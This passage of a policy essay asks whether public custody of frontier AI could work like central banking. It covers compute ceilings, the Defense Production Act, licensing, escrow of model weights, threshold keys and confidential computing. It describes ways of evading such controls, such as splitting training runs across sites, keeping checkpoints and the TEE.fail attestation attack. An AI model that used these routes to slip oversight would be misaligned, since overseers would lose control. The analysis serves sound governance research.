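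A narrower goal might work better. For instance, a legislature could tell the custodian to keep new hacking abilities from general release until defenders had used them for six months, and outsiders could check whether it had done so. But this would address only one kind of danger, and open-weight developers could still release a similar model before the six months were up.

Even with a good policy instrument and a clear target, a custodian of AI would have to judge particular cases, because a single training run or a single customer could do most of the damage. The Fed tries to influence total spending and doesn't need to know which household took out which loan. Governments do judge individual banks, but they do so as supervisors. A public holder of compute could slow the growth of the largest models, but the analogy with money doesn't show that it could make AI safe the way a central bank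 can keep inflation low.

### Private banks create most money

Another objection to the analogy is that central banks don't issue most money. Bank deposits made up 97% of the money the British public held in December 2013, and commercial banks create most of those deposits by lending.

When a bank approves a £200,000 mortgage, it adds £200,000 to the borrower's account rather than handing over savings that somebody else has deposited. That balance is a debt the bank owes the borrower. The bank also records the mortgage, which is a debt the borrower owes the bank. The public now has £200,000 more money, which disappears when the borrower repays the loan.

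Next the borrower buys a house from somebody who uses another bank. The lender transfers £200,000 of reserves to the seller's bank, so it loses the deposit and the reserves but keeps the loan. If it did this every day, it would run out of reserves, so it has to attract new deposits or borrow from other banks, at rates that follow the central bank's. If those funds cost 4% and the mortgage pays 6%, the bank earns a margin of £4,000 in the first year, before its other costs. If the central bank raises rates until funds cost 5%, the margin on the same mortgage falls to £2,000, and the bank will charge new borrowers more or lend less.

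Banks first decide how much they can profitably lend, and the central bank then supplies the reserves they need. A central bank can therefore control conditions in a much larger private system while issuing only a small part of that system's money. Many textbooks describe the process the other way round, with the central bank fixing the quantity of reserves and banks multiplying it into a larger quantity of deposits, but the Bank of England economists reject this account.

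Interest rates alone don't keep bank lending in check. Banks can misjudge whether borrowers will repay, or rely too heavily on deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment. Competition does little to restrain lending when all banks expand together, because each gains deposits from the others' lending as well as losing some of its own. Regulators therefore require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses and enough liquid assets to meet withdrawals. After the financial crisis, Britain also created a Financial Policy Committee to look for risks to the whole system.

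Central banking is thus a poor model for complete public custody of AI, because it combines custody of one essential thing with supervision of the private banks that do most of the lending. A counterpart in AI might be a public body that controlled the chips for the largest training runs, while private developers designed the models, kept the weights and answered to a supervisor. Another might be a public body that pre-trained models and supplied them to private firms.

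These mixed arrangements would still lack one strength of the monetary system, which is that banks always need reserves. A developer with a finished model and its own chips needs nothing more from a public supplier. To keep its influence over the developer, the public body would have to control something the developer needed repeatedly, such as the chips that run the model or the daily key imagined earlier for Fable 5.

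### Full-reserve banking and the Chicago Plan

Complete public custody more closely resembles full-reserve banking, in which private banks can no longer create money. A group of American economists proposed this during the Great Depression. Their proposal became known as the Chicago Plan, after Henry Simons of the University of Chicago, its strongest supporter. Banks would have to back every dollar of deposits with a dollar of government money. They could lend only retained earnings or money they had first borrowed from somebody else.

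Irving Fisher of Yale argued in 1936 that the plan would make credit booms and slumps easier to control, end bank runs and greatly reduce public and private debt. Benes and Kumhof (2012) tested his claims in *The Chicago Plan Revisited*, using a mathematical model of the US economy. Both men worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the paper gave their own views, not the Fund's.

In their model, the change happens in a single period. Banks first borrow reserves worth 184% of GDP from the Treasury, enough to back all their deposits. The government then uses most of this new claim on the banks to cancel the government bonds the banks hold and to pay off mortgages, consumer loans and some business loans. Banks also pay out part of their equity and replace it with a Treasury loan of the same amount.

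| Banks' balance sheet, % of GDP | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0 | 184 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 0 |
| Loans for physical investment | 80 | 80 |
| Other loans | 100 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **200** | **264** |
| Deposits | 184 | 184 |
| Loans from the Treasury | 0 | 71 |
| Equity | 16 | 9 |
| **Total liabilities and equity** | **200** | **264** |

Depositors have as much money as before, and reserves now match every deposit, so a run cannot make a bank fail. Government debt falls from 80% of GDP to 60%, and the Treasury is owed 71% of GDP, which makes net public debt about minus 11%. Benes and Kumhof found support for all four of Fisher's claims. They also found that output would eventually rise by almost 10%, because interest rates and taxes would be lower and banks would spend less on monitoring loans. Inflation could fall to zero without making monetary policy harder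 to run.

These large benefits from changing who creates money come from a model, not from a country's experience. Much of the gain depends on investors accepting lower interest rates once debts have fallen. In a review also titled *The Chicago Plan Revisited*, Hermann supported full-reserve banking and called the research important, but considered the type of model its main defect. Other critics feared that issuing so much government money would cause high inflation. Benes and Kumhof replied that neither their theory nor monetary history gave this fear much support.

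A harder problem is that people might invent substitutes for money outside the banks. If an investment fund issued debts that savers could cash easily, savers might treat them as deposits, and private money creation would resume. Benes and Kumhof let banks fund loans only with equity and Treasury credit in their main version, and warn that funds which issue debt would need strict regulation. Even a complete public monopoly on money would therefore need supervisors to look for substitutes. A complete public monopoly on frontier AI would need them too, since developers could turn to foreign chips, smaller training runs or distillation.

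The Chicago Plan would give the government a monopoly on creating money but let banks choose their borrowers. Similarly, a public body could hold all frontier compute and weights while private companies proposed training runs and built products. But the public body would have to decide which proposals to accept, a more intrusive role than issuing money.

### The Swiss vote of June 2018

On 10 June 2018, Switzerland voted on a proposal for a form of full-reserve banking, titled "For crisis-safe money: Money creation by the National Bank only!" (Swiss government, *Popular vote of 10 June 2018*). Supporters said notes and coins made up only about 10% of Swiss money (The Local, *Swiss voters reject sovereign money initiative*, 2018). They wanted the Swiss National Bank to create the rest as well and lend it to commercial banks, which would lend it on. They hoped this would prevent another crisis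 like that of 2008 (Swissinfo, *Massive defeat for ‘sovereign money’ initiative*).

Only 24.3% of voters agreed. The Swiss National Bank, which would have gained the new power, led the opposition, according to Central Banking's *Swiss reject radical monetary proposals*. BusinessWorld's *Swiss reject ‘dangerous experiment’ to radically change how banks lend money* reported that the bank and the government argued the change could cripple the economy and complicate monetary policy. Wikipedia's *2018 Swiss sovereign-money initiative* records that Martin Wolf of the Financial Times urged a yes vote because he thought existing regulation would not prevent another major crisis, while the economist L. Randall Wray thought such proposals foolish.

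The result counts against using central banking as a precedent for complete custody, since Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give their central bank a monopoly on money, and the bank itself opposed it. It doesn't show that full-reserve banking would fail, because voters may have preferred a system they knew to one that no modern economy had tried.

AI could still justify more public control than money does. When bank supervision fails, the damage can be terrible, but a government can rescue the banks, repay depositors and write better rules. It cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied the weights.

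## Public control of training compute

Many governments own large computers, and most rich countries are buying more of them for AI, but no government controls who may train a frontier model. "Public compute" can mean three different things:

- Research capacity is computing time that a government gives, or rents cheaply, to universities, laboratories and small companies.
- Frontier capacity is a public machine large enough to train a model as good as the best private ones.
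- Exclusive control means that nobody can train a frontier model except on public machines or with a public body's consent.

Only exclusive control resembles a central bank's monopoly on issuing money. Research capacity helps scientists who could never afford a large cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one job), but it gives the government no control over Google. Frontier capacity would let a government train and study its own model, but OpenAI could carry on as before, just as opening a large commercial bank wouldn't let a state set the interest rate.

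### How many chips a frontier run needs

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, and the developer wants to finish in 100 days. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so it sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, which gives:

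Chips needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 145,000

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $4.3 billion, before the developer paid for buildings, cables and electricity.

### What governments own and plan

The US Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest scientific computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 chips roughly comparable to H100s. It could in principle finish the run in 11 months, but the department bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If the department builds it as announced, Solstice could finish the run in about two months. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, so the government may have to share the machine.

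The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. The programme's director, Darío Gil, wants to open advanced computing to scientists and engineers across the country, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The programme drew more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and supported 297 projects, a total also reported in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

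Genesis mostly provides research capacity, and it depends on gifts from the industry that a custodian would have to control. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. If the department spent all of that on chips at $30,000 each, it would get fewer than 16,000.

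The National AI Research Resource is a smaller American program to give academics computing time, data and models. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, using resources that agencies and companies contributed.

By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers, such as JUPITER in Germany, that also support companies and researchers. The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. A gigafactory would have frontier capacity by the standard of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. But the plan relies on private investors, who will expect to use or sell much of the computing time.

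Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. Its 5,448 chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of uninterrupted use, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The government planned to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

Public capacity in China is harder to count because local governments, state telecoms companies and private firms often build data centres together. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had built at least 150 AI data centres by the end of 2024, and cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Many of these sites had unsuitable chips or were too far from customers. A government can therefore own many chips and still lack a cluster suitable for training a frontier model.

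| Machine | Owner or sponsor | AI chips | Cost | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | UK government | 5,448 | £225 million | 7.3 years |
| JUPITER | EU and Germany | About 24,000 | €500 million | 20 months |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | About 44,500 | $600 million | 11 months |
| Solstice (announced 2025) | US Department of Energy, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 | Not published | 2 months |
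| One EU gigafactory (planned) | Public and private partners | About 100,000 | About €4 billion, if five share the fund equally | 5 months |
| Colossus, as of 2025 | xAI | About 200,000 | About $6 billion for chips at $30,000 each | 2.4 months |

These times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 9 × 10¹⁴ for Solstice's chips. They are rough because a machine designed for scientific simulation may train AI models less efficiently.

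Colossus, in Memphis, was not the largest private cluster by the end of 2025. Amazon announced that October that it was running nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, though each is slower than an H100. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI, and planned to spend more in 2026. In 2025 they spent, on average, more every five days than the agencies' $5 billion for Genesis.

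### Buying capacity and getting the best chips first

A rich government could afford frontier capacity. If buildings, networks and power cost as much as the chips, the 145,000-chip cluster would cost nearly $9 billion, less than an aircraft carrier. But the government would have to keep buying chips as training runs grew. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A run of that size would need about 58 million H100s for 100 days.

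Buying compute also doesn't stop others from buying it. To gain exclusive control by purchase alone, the government would have to outbid the richest companies for nearly every advanced chip and also buy the chips they already own. Chipmakers would respond to its orders by expanding production, so it would have to buy even more chips.

A cheaper method would give a public project first claim on each new generation of chips. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and the public project takes the whole first year's output, a private developer could still match 145,000 new chips with 290,000 old ones, which several companies already have. Priority would therefore raise private developers' costs without stopping them. It would hinder them more where electricity is scarce, because older chips use more power for the same work.

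Congress has considered a related rule, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out. Nvidia opposed the measure, and would presumably resist more strongly if the government put its own project ahead of the company's largest American customers.

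### The Defense Production Act

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that promote national defence. If the Energy Department placed such an order for 145,000 chips, Nvidia would have to fill it before Microsoft's. The government would still pay, and Microsoft would keep the chips it already had. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

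The act's allocation power goes further, because it lets the president control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might use it to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could do a frontier training run. This would effectively ban other frontier runs without nationalising any company. She adds that people dispute whether it would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

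The legal conditions give some reason for doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship. The act defines national defence broadly, including homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But these conditions concern the government's need for the material. A president who only wanted to stop OpenAI from training a dangerous model would have no such need, unless he also planned a very large public project. The act is therefore more useful to a government that wants to speed up its own AI development than to one that wants to slow everybody down.

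The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire later that month. Those powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, and a spending bill in the Congressional Record (2026) extended them again to 11 December. The president signed that bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so a permanent end seems unlikely. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although they can arguably still place orders under old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Even a short lapse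 would be awkward for a custodian that depended on the act, whereas the Fed keeps its power to issue reserves when Congress misses a deadline.

A bill to renew the act until 2031, H.R. 7688, might also make the act less useful for exclusive control. The bill passed its House committee 41 to 0 in April 2026 but still had no Senate companion in August. The March version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop the president from controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market for more than a year, though he could extend this by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress. That would leave time for several 100-day training runs before private developers could freely buy chips again.

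An allocation order also cannot make factories produce more chips than they have capacity for. In October 2026 Trump announced that he would use the act to spend $150 million on increasing gasoline and diesel production. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, saw "no slack in U.S. refining", according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. If chip factories are equally busy, every chip the government gets would otherwise have gone to another customer, at least until the factories expand. A custodian would probably welcome that, but the customer would have good reason to sue.

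### Licensing large clusters

A government could instead leave the chips in private hands and require a licence to gather or use a large number of them. In the progression Belfield describes, developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier run and send it a risk assessment. Later they would have to make a structured case that the run was safe enough, and might need the regulator's approval before starting, much as a company does before launching a rocket. A developer that refused to comply could not build up enough chips for the run.

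Data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors could check for undeclared training runs by sending electronic challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with an undeclared run might fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy, but not what it was computing.

Licensing would cost the government far less than buying chips, and it could start with the few companies that can afford a frontier run. But it would not count as custody under the two-question test, because a developer could still break the law on its own machines. To turn licensing into custody, the government could build or lease the only sites with enough power for a frontier run, or require chips to have locks that a public body had to renew. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research on controls inside chips, mainly as a way to check that countries are keeping an agreement.

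### The falling ceiling

Under exclusive control, the custodian would have to limit both the size of private developers' clusters and the number of calculations in each training run. If it wanted to reserve runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for itself but only banned private clusters of 145,000 H100s or more, a developer with 100,000 chips could still reach that total in 145 days. The custodian would also have to stop developers from presenting one long run as several short ones.

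Better algorithms make the problem harder. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which makes algorithms nearly three times as efficient each year. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer could then match today's 145,000-chip run with about 48,000 chips, and the custodian would have to lower the ceiling to that number to hold private models to the same capability.

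| Length of run | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 289,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 days | 145,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 days | 72,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 365 days | 40,000 | 13,000 | 4,400 |

The Epoch researchers estimated a halving time of five to 14 months, so the 100-day ceiling after one year could be between about 27,000 and 80,000 chips. Faster chips would lower the ceiling further, so a sensible law would count computing power instead of chips.

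Each reduction in the ceiling would affect more owners. At 48,000 chips, xAI would have to break up Colossus, which has 200,000, or let the custodian control it, even though the company bought the chips legally. After two years the ceiling would be 16,000, and JUPITER, a research machine, would exceed it. The custodian would then supervise scientists as well as a few rich companies.

Whether the ceiling has to fall depends on its purpose. A fixed ceiling might be enough to keep the public project ahead of private developers, because the public project can use better algorithms too. But keeping a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, out of private hands requires lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve. A low ceiling might slow that improvement, since researchers often need large experiments to test whether a new method works at scale. Researchers could still make progress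 with small models, though, and people who moved from the public project to private companies would take ideas with them.

### Training spread over several sites

A limit on the number of chips in one building would be easy to avoid if developers could split a training run among several buildings. The main obstacle is communication, because the software has to combine what each site's copy of the model has learned. For a model with a trillion weights, this means sending about two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the software combines the copies after every 15-second training step, the chips will spend most of their time waiting.

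Researchers have found ways for training sites to communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train alone for about 500 steps before combining the results. In the example, the sites would then communicate for 160 seconds after more than two hours of training, a delay of about 2%. DeepMind's first tests used small models, so they do not show that the method works equally well at the frontier. Google did train its largest Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, using fast links between them.

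A developer could train a model across three sites with 50,000 chips each instead of in a single cluster of 150,000, perhaps at some loss of efficiency. If one company owns all three sites, a custodian can add up its chips. The total would be harder to find if the developer rented the chips from different cloud companies under different names. To catch this, the custodian would need to know who was using each fairly large cluster and whether the clusters were exchanging updates to a model. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training or algorithms would make his proposals much less attractive.

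To spread a training run across several sites, a developer still needs fast links, reliable software and staff who can manage failures at those sites. A custodian that only wanted to delay reckless developers might be satisfied if these requirements slowed them down and made them easier to notice.

### Reinforcement learning and everyday use

Many rules about compute are based on the assumption that pre-training uses most of it. In reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful methods more likely. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If the chart is accurate, a ceiling on pre-training alone would have missed about half of the compute used to train the model.

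Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts. Separate groups of chips can do this and send back only the text and the grades. If a custodian pre-trained a model and then gave private companies the weights, those companies could make it much more capable without building a frontier-scale cluster.

Custodians would also have to decide what to do about chips that run models for customers. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights could read or write 2.5 quadrillion tokens with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Many of those tokens went through smaller models, but the comparison suggests that a large company's everyday service could use as much compute in a few months as a frontier training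 run.

If the law exempted chips that serve customers, a company could quietly move them to training at night or during a slow month. If it covered them, the custodian would control a large part of the cloud industry, and a mistake could shut down hospitals' software or delay payments. Inspectors might be able to tell training from serving customers, since training usually involves much more communication between chips. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it mixes the two.

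A company could also get better results from a permitted model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies on the same research problem. A ceiling on training compute would not limit this use of compute. To limit it, the custodian would need to control how much compute each user could have for any purpose, which is a far bigger job than approving a few training runs a year.

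### Chips abroad

Exclusive control in one country would not cover developers elsewhere. American law can reach Nvidia and the foreign operations of American companies to some extent. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, where an American priority order does not bind it. American companies are also building computing sites abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The US government could order OpenAI to stop a training run there, but the Emirati government would decide whether to admit inspectors.

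Developers in countries that refused to take part could make up for slower chips by using more of them. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a Chinese developer whose chips are a third as fast as H100s would again need 145,000 chips. The electricity would be expensive, but a government determined to catch up might pay for it.

Belfield would use access to chips to bring other countries in. Only countries whose AI rules passed international inspection could import the most advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could eventually run frontier training jointly. The offer would not affect chips other countries already own, which will keep working for years.

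## Model weights held in escrow

Escrow applies to models that have already been trained, which control over training compute hardly affects. In escrow, a third party holds an asset, or the keys to it, and may release it only on stated conditions. Escrow of model weights could serve three purposes: preserving a model if its developer fails, letting an overseer examine it, and requiring the overseer's consent to use it. Only escrow that requires consent is custody, because under the other two kinds the developer keeps a working copy and can run it as it likes. Developers have taken small steps towards preservation and examination, but no frontier developer has publicly agreed to need someone else's consent to run its own model.

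### Preserving a model if its developer fails

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A hospital that buys a records system usually gets a version its computers can run but its engineers can't easily change. If the supplier went bankrupt, nobody could fix faults in it. The hospital can therefore insist that the supplier deposit the source code, which programmers can read and edit, with an escrow agent. The agent hands it over if the supplier fails or stops maintaining the product. Careful customers also pay the agent to check that the deposit is complete.

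This would be awkward for a frontier model. If a records system has fifty customers, the agent can give each of them the code. OpenAI has many millions of users, and giving the weights to all of them would make a private model open-weight. The agent would instead have to choose a single successor, perhaps another developer, and somebody would have to judge whether it was fit to have the model.

Developers' own pledges are more modest. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to bring old models back for users and researchers. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation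 commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But the pledge involves no third party and doesn't cover the company's failure, which is the main reason for software escrow. Cost is not an obstacle, since storing a two-terabyte model at two cents per gigabyte a month costs about $500 a year.

A developer could let outsiders check such a promise without showing them the weights. It would register a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and regularly publish a mathematical proof that it still has a matching file. An auditor would need to confirm at the start that the file contained the real model.

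### Letting an overseer examine a model

To test a model, an overseer has to bring the weights and the test questions together, and each side may want to keep its material secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers want to protect both their weights and their training methods. A government may not want a company to see its questions about biological weapons. A company that saw the questions could also train its model to do well on them.

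*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. Each side could refuse any computation, and the enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both had approved. The test itself took under two hours. However, the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner expect that the largest models would need much more engineering but no new fundamental research.

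An overseer also needs to know that customers are using the model it tested. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes an enclave that hashes the weights when it starts and signs that hash along with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The overseer could then check which model produced a particular answer, but would learn nothing about copies running outside the enclave.

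### Making use depend on consent

For custody, the developer must have no usable copy of its own. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Software encrypts the weights with a random key, and the developer deletes every unencrypted copy. The developer can keep the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The software splits the key into shares and sends them to several holders.
3. To run the model, the developer sends the holders a request that names the model, the software, the data centre and the length of the run. Each holder who agrees releases a share.
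4. The machines in the data centre prove that they are genuine and have loaded the approved software. They then receive the shares, rebuild the key and decrypt the weights inside protected memory.
5. When the permission expires, the machines erase the key and the decrypted weights, and the developer has to ask again.

The proof in step four is called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash. A key holder anywhere can then check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

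Developers can already buy something similar for their own protection. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for developers whose customers want to run a model in their own data centres. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how the customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a "key broker" and returns a signed report combining the challenge with a hash of its software. The broker checks that the report is genuine and recent, then sends the key in a form that only that machine can open. If anything fails to match, it sends no key. The developer sets the conditions and keeps the original weights, so this isn't public custody, despite the name. It would become public custody if a public body ran the broker and the developer gave them up.

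Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine founding countries each hold part of a model's encrypted weights, and that decrypting them require the agreement of two-thirds of those countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes in the project but would need five other countries to agree to unlock a model. The proposal applies only "if technically feasible", and its author describes the note as work in progress.

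### Splitting a key among several holders

A threshold key is split among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. His method is better than cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and the loss of any piece would make the rest useless.

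Suppose the key is the number 6, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The software picks two random numbers, here 3 and 1, and uses them to form a parabola:

f(x) = 6 + 3x + x²

The key is the value at x = 0. Each holder receives the value at a different point:

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, f(x) | 10 | 16 | 24 | 34 | 46 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by working backwards. Their shares rise by 6 and then by 8. On a parabola these steps always grow by the same amount, here 2, so the step before must have been 4. Subtracting that from holder 1's share gives the key, 10 − 4 = 6. Any other three holders can find the key with slightly longer algebra.

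Holders 1 and 2 have only 10 and 16, and many parabolas pass through those two points. But if all the numbers are whole, they can work out that the key is even. Real systems remove this clue by dividing by a prime number and keeping only the remainder. With the prime 17, the five shares become 10, 16, 7, 0 and 12, and two holders can't rule out any of the 17 possible keys. A typical real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

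If each holder is independently corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly three of the five are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five gives about a 0.86% chance that at least three are corrupt, compared with 10% for a single holder. Holders can also be unavailable because they are ill, offline or unwilling to cooperate. The table shows the risk of misuse, and the risk of being locked out if each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1.

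| Shares needed | Enough corrupt holders to use the key | Too few available holders to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 6 of 9, as in Forethought's proposal | 0.006% | 0.8% |

The calculation depends heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If one official can direct three of the five, anyone who corrupts that official gets the key. Even a 5% chance that a government could force three holders to cooperate raises the total risk from 0.86% to about 5.8%, and adding more holders whom the same government could force would leave it above 5%. Who appoints the holders therefore matters more than how many there are. Holders are also less independent if they all use the same software, because they share its flaws.

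The protected machines themselves have to combine the shares and rebuild the key. If the holders did this on an ordinary computer, whoever ran it could copy the key and never need the holders' consent again.

### Confidential computing in 2025 and 2026

Running software in enclaves is known as confidential computing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that enclaves could in principle protect a model from pre-training onwards, but describes running a finished model in one as easier. Recent speed tests support this.

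*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that language models ran 4–8% slower on protected H100s, and that larger jobs slowed less. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger slowdowns on a single H100 with models of up to 30 billion weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that badly configured software caused most of the slowdown on a machine with eight newer B200 chips.

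| Test | Chips | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running models under heavy load | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | Running models, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | Running models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

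Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that the chips calculate about as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting the data they send to each other, which is why training slows down more. In one training format that uses less precise numbers, each step took 24% longer.

Nobody appears to have published a test of frontier training in this mode. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would need 145,000 chips, or about 18,000 machines of the kind Asad and Grunseid tested. If the loss stayed at 13%, the developer would need about 19,000 extra chips to finish on time, costing roughly $570 million. The loss could be much higher, because confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between chips in different machines, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slower one. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among all 72 AI chips in a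 rack. The technology outlet VentureBeat called it the first system to protect a whole rack. A frontier run would still need about 2,000 such racks.

Speed matters less than whether the protection holds against the developer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between an Intel server's processor and its memory and extracted the key that signs attestations. An attacker with that key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has taken its key.

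A remote hacker could not carry out this attack, but a developer that owns the data centre could. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against an owner with tools and time. A custodian would therefore need inspectors in the building or its own data centre, so holding weights in escrow would start to require control of compute as well.

### Copies, successors and daily use

The developer trains the weights and so has them before they go into escrow. During training, the software regularly saves copies called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. An engineer who kept one of the last checkpoints would have a model almost as good as the finished one. A hash can show that the developer deposited the right file, but not that the developer deleted every other copy.

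One remedy is to seal the weights from the beginning. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes training inside attested chips, which make the keys for the checkpoints and the final model from random numbers that every party supplies. Nobody can obtain those keys unless all the parties agree. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) instead proposes having many participants train a model together, each handling only part of it. The parts keep changing so that pieces from different moments don't fit together. But the method assumes that no participant has more than a small share of the computing power, which would be false if one developer owned the whole cluster.

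Outsiders must also be able to confirm that the seal works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers keeping weights in a few buildings, where another country could verify that they are secure even against insiders. It warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

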